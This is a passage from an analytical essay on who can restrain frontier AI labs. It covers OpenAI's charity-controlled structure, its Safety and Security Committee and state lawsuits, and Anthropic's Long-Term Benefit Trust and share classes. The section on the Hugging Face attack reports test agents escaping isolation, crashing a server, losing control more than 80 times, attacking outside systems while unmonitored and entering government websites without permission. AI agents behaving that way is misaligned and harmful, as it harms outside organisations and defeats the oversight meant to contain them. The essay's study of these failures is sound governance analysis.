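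That episode is strong evidence that a board may not survive using its power, but weaker evidence that shares were the reason. The staff may simply have trusted Altman, or thought that the board had explained itself badly. The chapter admits that it can only speculate. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. Nobody knows how OpenAI's staff would have reacted if the board had stopped a dangerous release and published the test results.

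One remedy the chapter considers is tying employees' shares to safety, so that they receive more after three years without accidents and fewer if something goes wrong. A board that had already drifted from its mission might measure safety too generously, so the chapter would prefer an outside referee such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Timing is harder to fix, because work done today might cause a disaster in ten years, and few researchers would wait that long for their pay.

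Another remedy is to borrow money and pay staff and suppliers in cash. Scholars have designed two kinds of debt for companies with a social mission. A company need not repay a "corporate social responsibility bond" if it meets its social goals. "Flexible low yield paper" is a low-interest loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Suppose a lab borrowed $1 billion on terms that would give the lenders 5 per cent of the company if it gave up its mission. If the lab were then worth $100 billion, the lenders would receive shares worth $5 billion at the other owners' expense, so investors and staff would have a reason to defend the mission. But few lenders would accept such terms, and frontier labs need tens of billions of dollars. The chapter concludes that citizens who take the dangers seriously shouldn't leave the problem to private arrangements, because sceptical investors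 and researchers can always go to a less careful lab.

A stock-market listing lets staff sell their shares for cash, which may loosen their financial tie to the company, but it also brings in the scattered shareholders whom Hart and Zingales worried about. A takeover bidder would still struggle to gain control if a separate body elected most of the board.

### When the body answers to nobody

If a governing body can withstand investors, staff and suppliers, there may also be nobody who can correct it. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people to oversee Anthropic's decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He added that he had seen nothing in the company's prospectus that explicitly required managers to leave release decisions to the board.

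Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman, raised a similar concern about chief executives in a November 2026 interview with The Verge's podcast *Decoder*. According to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026), she said that we are in a bad way if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, and that she wanted different structures, with more people and more points of view. She also said she would "of course" vote to dismiss Altman again.

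Adding trustees helps if they are reasonably reliable and think for themselves. If each of five trustees has an 80 per cent chance of standing firm under pressure, and they decide independently, a majority stands firm 94 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the figure falls to 32 per cent, which is worse than relying on one of them. If the trustees share the same friends and opinions, five may be little better than one. So Toner's remedy reduces Frazier's gamble only if the selection process brings in people who would disagree with one another.

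Whitehead, in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*, objects that OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company SpaceX have written their own rules in place of well-tested checks on corporate power. She concedes that most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis met the usual criteria for good governance on paper. Commercial structures can also leave one person in charge, as at SpaceX, where Musk and other insiders hold shares with ten times the votes of ordinary ones, giving him a clear majority of the votes. Outside investors can't remove him, so a lab with that structure would be no more accountable than one under a board of trustees.

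Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design Anthropic's trust, reply more directly in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They explain that trustees serve one-year terms, so their fellow trustees regularly reconsider them, and that they must consult the company about new appointments. The company and large, long-standing shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

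These checks make the trustees answerable mainly to the people whose profits they may have to limit. As *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out, shareholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but presumably not trustees who let a dangerous and profitable release go ahead. One-year terms make it as easy to drop a stubborn trustee as a lazy one. Accountability to investors therefore corrects excessive caution but does little about insufficient caution. An attorney general can correct both, but relying on one gives a politician influence over a powerful technology.

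Supporters can also answer the objection by proposing narrow powers for the body. If a committee that can only delay releases delays one by mistake, the lab loses money and the public waits longer for a useful product. The power to dismiss a chief executive is broader and needs stronger outside checks. But outsiders will notice a pointless delay more easily than a failure to act. If a committee approves 20 releases in a row, outsiders can't tell whether all 20 were safe or nobody looked closely.

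When he joined OpenAI's safety committee, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge all AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. That would make the character of committee members matter less, but it requires labs to disclose more than they do now. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because the law requires companies to publish so little. A governing body could help by publishing the risk estimate it saw before each release decision and its reasons for allowing or stopping the release.

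## OpenAI: a charity in control of a company

OpenAI has had a charity at the top of its structure since 2015, and no similar governing body at another frontier lab has been under so much strain. Its history is therefore the best evidence on premise 3. The charity has twice come close to losing its power over the business, first when its directors tried to use that power and then when the company tried to end it.

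### From donations to capped profits

Donors gave the charity $130.5 million in its early years. By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that it needed billions for computers and staff, more than it could raise in donations, so it created a for-profit subsidiary in which investors could buy a stake. The charity's board controlled the subsidiary. *Not for Private Gain*, an April 2025 open letter, lists the other protections. Investors and staff signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's duty to its Charter came first, even if they lost their stake. Only a minority of directors could own part of the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that OpenAI had also reserved AGI technologies for the charity to govern.

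OpenAI also capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap belonged to the charity. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, so if the stake earned $5 billion, the charity would get the other $4 billion.

A cap also makes a dangerous gamble less attractive. The owners in the earlier example, who could gain $2 trillion or lose $1 trillion, would break even at a 67 per cent chance of catastrophe. Capping their gain at $500 billion would lower that to 33 per cent, which is still far above society's limit. A cap as high as 100 times the investment has no effect unless the company becomes enormously valuable, which is also when the temptation to take risks is greatest.

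### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 four of the charity's six directors dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no examples. One of the four was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, did not work at the company. Altman had his job back within five days, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep his board seat.

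Investors had no vote on the dismissal. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board and heard the news only minutes before the public did. But Microsoft ran the computers OpenAI depended on and had a licence to OpenAI's existing technology, so when it offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, OpenAI's researchers could leave without abandoning their work. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many also had money at stake, because the dismissal put a planned sale of their shares in doubt.

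The charity still had all its legal rights over the company, but the company was about to lose its staff. Toner reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with the mission. She may well have been right under charity law, since the charity's purpose was for AGI to benefit humanity, whether or not OpenAI survived. But a collapse would have sent the researchers to Microsoft, an ordinary corporation with no such purpose, so the board's willingness to accept a collapse gave it little leverage.

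The law firm WilmerHale's review, which OpenAI summarised publicly in March 2024, attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not obliged it to remove him. In a podcast interview that May, Toner said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors had learnt of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. On her account, safety was among the subjects on which the board could no longer rely on him, but the board was not trying to stop a particular model.

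The board therefore failed to hold its position in 2023, and nobody tested a safety veto. The staff would have had less to lose from a veto. If a board delays a release for four weeks and publishes the test results, everyone keeps their job and their shares, and a researcher who disagrees can at least see the reasons. Toner and McCauley themselves drew a wider lesson, writing in The Economist in 2024 that self-governance at AI companies cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

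### The plan to end the charity's control

In October 2024 investors put new money into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion, some on the condition that they could take it back with interest if OpenAI did not simplify its capital structure. That December OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself. The charity would receive shares and spend its money on health care, education and science.

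The open letter responded to this plan. Its signatories included former OpenAI employees, Geoffrey Hinton, and the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who had described how companies lose their social commitments. The letter began with the charity's stated purpose, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is one way to do that, and the charity could achieve its purpose even if another lab built AGI first. The signatories quoted Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

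The signatories supported premise 1 with OpenAI's own words. Altman had signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and OpenAI's website warned that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm to the world. For premise 2, they cited how much value OpenAI might capture. In 2020 Altman had imagined it capturing "the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything of value that anyone could ever reach, and had said that no single group of investors should own that. With so much money at stake, the signatories expected investors' interests to eventually conflict with humanity's, and the founders had put a charity in charge for that reason.

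Their version of premise 3 is that, under the plan, the two attorneys general would have lost their power to hold the people running the business to a duty to the public, and only shareholders could have sued.

Their boldest claim was that no sale price could compensate the charity for losing control. They argued that a charity must legally use its assets for the purpose for which it received them, and that schools and hospitals are a different purpose from safe AGI. They also argued that no sum could now buy as much influence over AGI as the charity already had. They compared the plan to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

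The practical claim is too strong if taken literally, because control helps the mission only if it changes what the company does. The charity's shares were later worth $130 billion. If the lives of everyone now alive are worth $8,000 trillion, a conservative estimate, then cutting existential risk by about one in 60,000 is worth the same amount. The charity should refuse to sell at that price if control lowers the risk by more than $130 billion of well-chosen grants would. But if its directors would never overrule the company, they should take the money. The legal claim does not depend on this calculation.

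The signatories also doubted that the charity would be paid for giving up control. The charity already had an economic interest in the subsidiary, and OpenAI proposed to exchange that interest for shares of fair value, without putting a price on the control the charity would give up.

OpenAI argued that the plan would create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history and multiply its donors' gifts many times. It added that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who financed the mission. A spokesperson also pointed out that Anthropic and xAI were already PBCs. The signatories answered that the board could always consider investors' interests when doing so served the mission, so the change would matter only when doing so did not serve the mission.

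They were also unconvinced by the argument that OpenAI needed to keep up with its rivals, because that would serve the mission only if humanity were better off with OpenAI in the lead. They cited evidence against this, including reports of hurried safety testing and a broken promise to give 20 per cent of the company's computing power to the team working on AGI safety. They added that if the fear was that a Chinese company would win, OpenAI could help another American lab.

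They also pointed out that investors had complained about the profit caps, but that OpenAI had never explained why it also had to end the charity's control. Later events support this point. On 5 May 2025, after talks with the two attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control and that it would remove the caps. Investors have since valued the company at $1.25 trillion. OpenAI could evidently raise money under a charity's control, although that control was by then weaker than it had been in 2019.

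### What survived the restructuring

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, when the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of it, Microsoft held 27 per cent, and staff and other investors owned the rest. The 74 per cent outside the Foundation's hands is a share of the company's value, though Fortune (2026) described it as control the Foundation had ceded. The Foundation also holds Class N stock, which gives it alone the right to appoint the PBC's directors.

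According to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not for Private Gain, the coalition that grew out of the open letter, holders of two-thirds of the shares can remove directors, as the Foundation can, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow shares and the Foundation votes its 26 per cent against, the other shareholders would need about nine-tenths of their own votes. The power is therefore hard to use, but a director who expects to anger every large investor at once has some reason to consider it.

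The coalition compared three structures, and the table summarises its findings.

| | Structure of 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's power over the business | Its board runs the business | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints all directors and approves safety decisions |
| Mission and profit | Mission first | Directors balance them, at best | Mission alone on safety and security, balance on the rest |
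| Attorneys general | Oversee the business through the charity | Almost no oversight | Oversee the charity's powers and 20 conditions |
| Charity's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion (9–19%) | 26% (about $130 billion), plus a warrant |
| Control of AGI itself | Charity | Company | Company, apart from the safety powers |

The warrant gives the Foundation more shares if the value of the PBC's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion in October 2025, so the target is about $5 trillion, ignoring new shares. The coalition objected that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed. The Foundation's 26 per cent stake does too, since it would receive about a quarter of the profit from any risky release.

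### The attorney general's conditions

The Foundation's safety powers come mainly from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed in return for the state not objecting to the restructuring. Its most important clause requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not shareholders' financial interests. In the previous section's example, where a four-week delay cost a lab $2 billion and spared other people an expected $10 billion, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the $2 billion.

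Directors could still consider profit by arguing that the mission requires the company to stay at the frontier, and that staying there takes revenue. They could also classify a launch date as a commercial question, to which the ordinary duty to balance applies. OpenAI has not published how it separates safety decisions from other decisions. The coalition regretted that the clause does not explicitly cover matters like lobbying, where profit and the mission can also conflict.

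The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), part of the Foundation's board, can require changes to safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The two companies also agreed to sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. Neither that contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority is public. The committee oversees both development and deployment, but the memorandum explicitly lets it halt only releases, so outsiders cannot tell whether it could stop a training run or an internal test.

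The memorandum gives the public protections that a PBC on its own would not. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive the same information as the board. The memorandum also required that, within a year, at least one more director serve only on the Foundation's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same requirement among that state's conditions. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in its own special rights, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute.

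### Two boards with nearly the same members

In October 2025 Kolter was the only director of the Foundation who did not also sit on the PBC's board. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that Page Hedley, who helped organise the open letter, saw the mission-only rule and the SSC's powers as "silver linings". But he thought the overlap between the boards greatly weakened the power to hire and fire the PBC's directors, because the Foundation's directors would mostly be dismissing themselves. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the charity's control "illusory" and said there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

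One advantage of the overlap is that directors who sit on both boards know what the company is doing, which the Foundation's earlier directors complained they did not. The two sets of duties also agree on safety decisions, since the PBC's directors must put the mission first too. The overlap does more harm on questions outside the mission-only rule, such as how much money to raise or how fast to expand, which affect the pace of the AI race but are not formally about safety.

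A legal rule also cannot remove a director's other interests. *OpenAI Report Card*, published by critics of the company a year after the restructuring, lists several. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers. The memorandum requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, but lets the PBC's board decide which directors qualify.

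The committee also seems to lack staff. Not for Private Gain (2026), the coalition's review of the first ten months, found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company, although it had hired people to give away money. The committee's members are part-time directors. When a lawyer asked Taylor in court whether the Foundation had staff for AI safety research, he replied that the PBC "ensures safety" and that the Foundation was a grantmaking organisation. The research does happen at the PBC, but his answer is odd because he chairs a board that can stop releases.

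Other complaints are weaker. The Report Card emphasized that the word "safety" had disappeared from the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings, a change Fortune also reported. But the charity's directors must pursue the mission in its certificate of incorporation, and that mission did not change under the memorandum.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued Altman and the company, accusing them of turning a charity into a business for private gain. The case went to trial in spring 2026. In May an advisory jury, whose findings a judge is free to reject, decided that Musk had brought his claims too late, and the judge agreed. Neither ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, so the result does not show what would happen if an attorney general brought a similar claim in time.

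The trial produced the best evidence so far that the SSC uses its powers. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more data before its final review. He also said nobody had pushed back.

Supporters of the argument can point to this testimony as a case of a charity's committee slowing down a leading lab. But Kolter did not explain why the delays happened, how long they lasted, or whether they came before or after the restructuring. The lack of resistance may mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that the delays did them little harm. The board also met no resistance until it fired Sam Altman in November 2023.

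### The attack on Hugging Face and the pauses that followed

The July attack on Hugging Face showed what can happen in day-to-day operations that a committee does not normally handle. Not for Private Gain reconstructed the weeks before it from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. In May, staff noticed AI agents exchanging messages between tests that should have been separate. On 27 June, investigators traced suspicious activity to a security evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed testing on 7 July. About 700 agents then took part in the attack, and OpenAI's monitoring system was not running on those tests.

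Several of these choices were safety decisions of the kind the memorandum was meant to govern, but employees seem to have made them during ordinary work. The rule against considering shareholders' interests applies to the PBC's directors and the committee, and has no direct effect on an engineer who decides whether to restart a test. It is not public whether the committee had heard of the earlier escapes, and it could not have stopped tests it did not know about. OpenAI later announced that the SSC would oversee the investigation.

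The attack is weaker evidence that control by a charity makes a lab less careful, because models made by Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems. However, the coalition judged OpenAI's case the most serious.

OpenAI then slowed or paused its work several times. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in its next model, Astra, and was pausing some of the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 18 August it promised new safeguards and slower training in the meantime. It restarted its largest training run ten days later and released Astra in early September. Late that month it disclosed that agents had entered government websites without permission, and paused training of its most advanced models. On 28 September it shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

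All these announcements came from the company. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) traced the September delay to OpenAI's own researchers. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reported that the SSC does have the final say on releases. Kolter had made no public comment on the incidents by then.

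The pauses can support opposite conclusions about premise 3. If managers shelved a finished model without anyone ordering them to, perhaps a lab does not need a body above it. But managers who know that a committee can refuse a release may hold back models they expect it to refuse, so the committee can influence releases without refusing any. OpenAI was also under pressure from bad publicity and a state investigation at the time. To separate these explanations, outsiders would need to know what the committee was told, what it asked for and when. The coalition asked OpenAI to disclose this in its first annual report on the mission, which was due by late October 2026 under the memorandum.

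The SSC could have closed one gap in advance. OpenAI had promised to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the "critical" level of danger, but it classified Astra as critical in hacking without updating the framework, and devised the safeguards as it went along. In May 2026 it had also published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework. Breaching it can lead to penalties under California's AI safety law, but it deals mostly with models used outside the company, and the Hugging Face attack began in an internal test.

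### Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop training from human preferences, to its board and to the SSC. He is also a non-voting observer on the PBC's board, according to *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). In his statement on joining, he put the risk of losing control of AI at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, but stressed that these figures were subjective and unstable. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's practices.

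Christiano's appointment partly addresses Weissman's complaint, since he does not sit on the other board and has said publicly that the company's precautions are inadequate. It also met the memorandum's requirement for another Foundation-only director about six weeks before the deadline. The Report Card called the appointment the bare minimum and suspected it was a publicity move after a bad summer.

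Its arithmetic is harder to dismiss than its guess about motives. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards. The full board presumably decides who serves on the committee, so those nine could outvote the other two, Kolter and Christiano, on that too. But two attorneys general would be watching, and a public resignation by either man would embarrass the company. The two are therefore harder to remove than one would expect from the vote count, at least while regulators and the press are paying attention.

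### Delaware and California investigate

The states that had approved the restructuring began to use their powers within a year. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware had served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. California had opened its own investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times.

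On 16 November California sued both the Foundation and the PBC, in a case whose allegations remain untested. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, misled the public about its safeguards, and answered the state's subpoenas with little more than published material. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that this is the company's own count of incidents, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

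California's complaint against the Foundation also quotes a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" that it attributes to current and former OpenAI employees. The quoted sentence appears word for word in the statement Christiano published when he joined the Foundation's board.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major lab had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the attorney general's office. Other labs did have similar incidents. That would be a weak defence if the court found that OpenAI had misled people about its own safeguards, but it would be a better defence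 against the charge that OpenAI's testing was unusually reckless.

The state's two claims rest on its unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance, which apply to any business. In these claims, California does not accuse the Foundation's directors of breaching their duty to the mission, or OpenAI of breaking the memorandum. A win for the state would show that ordinary law can be used against a careless lab, which would support critics of premise 4 more than supporters of charity control. The complaint is still indirectly relevant to the memorandum, because OpenAI agreed in 2025 to regular meetings that would give the attorney general timely information about its operations. If the state's account is accurate, the state did not learn what it needed to know from those meetings.

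California wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If the court counted one for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, or about five minutes of OpenAI's revenue. If it counted one for each of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million paying customers, on the theory that OpenAI misled them all, each defendant would owe $250 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to hand over any profits from the alleged misconduct.

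Attorney General Rob Bonta repeated in his newsletter on 22 November that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The state had filed its suit on 16 November, and OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6.2, the following day. No court had ruled on the claims by 22 November. The court order the state wants could matter more than the money, because a judge could directly impose controls on internal testing, whatever the SSC's unpublished contract allows.

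## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Like OpenAI's founders, they feared a catastrophe from AI, but instead of putting a charity in charge, they set up a small group of trustees who choose most of the directors and have no claim on the profits. The trustees do not run Anthropic or vote on its releases, so their influence depends on the directors they pick.

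### Why Anthropic wanted more than a public benefit corporation

When Anthropic introduced the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023, it argued that AI could have larger externalities than any before. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how its decisions affect them, but the general public cannot. Anthropic expected the usual rules of corporate governance to protect the public less well as externalities grew. It added that the laws and customs that restrain other dangerous industries had not caught up with AI.

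Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation (PBC), a legal form that allowed its directors to put the public first. But they had no incentive to do so, because only stockholders could elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic therefore wanted most of its directors to answer to people who did not gain from its profits.

Anthropic argued that public benefit and commercial success rarely conflict in daily business, so it did not expect the trust to interfere with ordinary commercial strategy. It intended the trust for extreme events. The trust could, for example, make sure that the company's leaders had a reason to test future models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market.

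### The trustees and their seats

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust, which under Delaware law serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Its purpose matches Anthropic's own, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly so that humanity benefits in the long run. It holds a special class of stock, Class T, which carries the right to elect and remove certain directors. An earlier version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in Anthropic's first investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design.

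The trust gained its power in steps. According to Morley and colleagues, it would elect one of five directors at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic said that a young company often works best with few overseers and that a slow start would let it correct mistakes. The company promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The trust chose Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. In February 2026 it added Chris Liddell, who had worked in the first Trump White House, and in April Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. With Narasimhan, the trust had chosen four of the seven directors, more than a year before the deadline.

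Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Paul Christiano ran a research group that studied how to keep AI systems under control, and Jason Matheny headed the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. The other three ran charities. Neil Buddy Shah led the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Kanika Bahl led Evidence Action, and Zach Robinson led Effective Ventures US. Matheny left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. Christiano now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

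Later trustees came from other fields. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined in 2025. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar who had helped lead California's working group on frontier models, followed in 2026. Shah, the trust's chair, told Anthropic that the trust needed leaders who understood how AI was changing the balance of power between nations. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, also joined and told Anthropic that the outcome of AI would depend partly "on the institutions we build around it". A September 2026 summary listed only three trustees, and Cuéllar was not among them.

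The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the LTBT still looked like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Such a body may be enough for choosing directors, which mostly requires knowing whom to trust. It is less adequate when the trustees have to judge a risk report themselves, because people who cannot tell whether a test was good must rely on the company's explanation of it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for people interested in effective charity, summarises an argument that at least one of the trust's directors had no visible interest in existential risk.

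### Five classes of share

Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock-market listing on 26 October 2026. The *Form S-1* (2026) describes five classes of stock, which almost completely separate voting power from financial interest.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Same as Class A |
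| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes the Class T directors, a majority of the board | None |
| F | A company belonging to the co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Class F is a single share, which the founders hold through a company called Founder LLC. Its members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each continuing founder has one vote on how the share is voted, and all the Class A holders together have the other 49.9 per cent of the votes. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can therefore decide a general vote. Anthropic warned buyers that they could not change the outcome of such a vote "regardless of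 how they vote".

In 2024, TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* noted that most of the $7 billion Anthropic had raised in a year came from Amazon and Google, and asked whether its structure could withstand pressure from them. Class N shares limit that pressure because they carry no general vote, so a partner cannot gain votes by buying more of them. The shares usually convert to Class A when the partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. But a partner that also supplies computing power can still threaten to withhold it, whatever class of shares it holds.

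### The seventh director

Anthropic correctly states that the Class T directors make up a majority of the board, but the trust has less control than this implies. According to La Nación, the trust alone elects three of the seven directors. The other stockholders elect another three, and the founders' 50.1 per cent decides those elections. The trust nominates the seventh director, who can break a tie, but it can neither appoint nor remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

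Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to fill such a committee, but it exempts a "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because the trust has power over the board, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL. This exemption lets an executive help decide whether the trust may have its fourth director.

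Still, the founders cannot install a seventh director of their own, because the trust makes the nomination and they can only consent to it or refuse. If the two sides disagree, they have to find somebody both can accept. That person may judge disputes between them sensibly, or may have been chosen only because they had never upset either side.

### Who can overrule the trust

According to International Business Times Australia, a 450-day transition begins if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment. Five of the seven founders would have to leave to trigger this, and founder control would last about 18 months after the fifth departure. With only three left, founder control would continue, and any two of them could direct 50.1 per cent of the general vote.

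After that, KSL reports, the board will split into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so elections will replace only about a third of it each year. Companies have used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers. Anthropic also planned for the Class T stock passing to someone who does not share the mission. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone.

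Until then, others can change or remove the trust. On the terms Morley and colleagues described in 2023, the trustees could change it by agreement with the stockholders or, before the trust gained its majority, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" for an experimental structure. The required supermajority rose as the trust's power grew, but Anthropic did not publish the thresholds in its 2023 account. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the trust might constrain nobody if stockholders could abolish it on undisclosed terms.

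Before the filing, a figure of 85 per cent circulated for this supermajority. If it applied to all votes under the new structure, the founders, with 50.1 per cent, would also need about 70 per cent of everyone else's votes, including some from large outside investors. But Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, found that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The creation of Class E, which votes on a few limited matters, fits his reading. The 85 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how secure the trust is now, because it suggests that the trust can't be overruled without outside investors.

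It is therefore Anthropic's employees who can overrule the trust, and many of them also hold ordinary shares. OpenAI's staff brought Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's staff would also have a formal vote. That vote could protect the company from eccentric trustees, since employees know a great deal about its models and many joined because of its mission. But the trust is least able to oppose the staff when they are united, for example against a delay that would cut the value of their shares.

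Founder control could last for decades, and the trust would become the strongest body only afterwards. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, Anthropic describes "Powerful AI" in its prospectus as able to exceed top human experts in nearly every intellectual field. If such systems arrive within a few years, the most dangerous decisions will probably come while the founders can still overrule the trust.

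### Could the trust stop a release?

The table applies the seven parts of override power to Anthropic.

| Part of override power | At Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Permission to forgo profit | Wide, and Anthropic warned investors that it might use it |
| Duty to do so | Directors must balance; trustees must see that they do |
| Control over the board | Trust picks three directors alone and nominates a fourth |
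| Authority to halt a release | Management and the board, not the trust |
| Independent information | Trustees can request it, with exceptions |
| Standing to enforce | Stockholders above a threshold; for the trust, the company and some large stockholders |
| Surviving a refusal | Founders and employees can overrule the trust |

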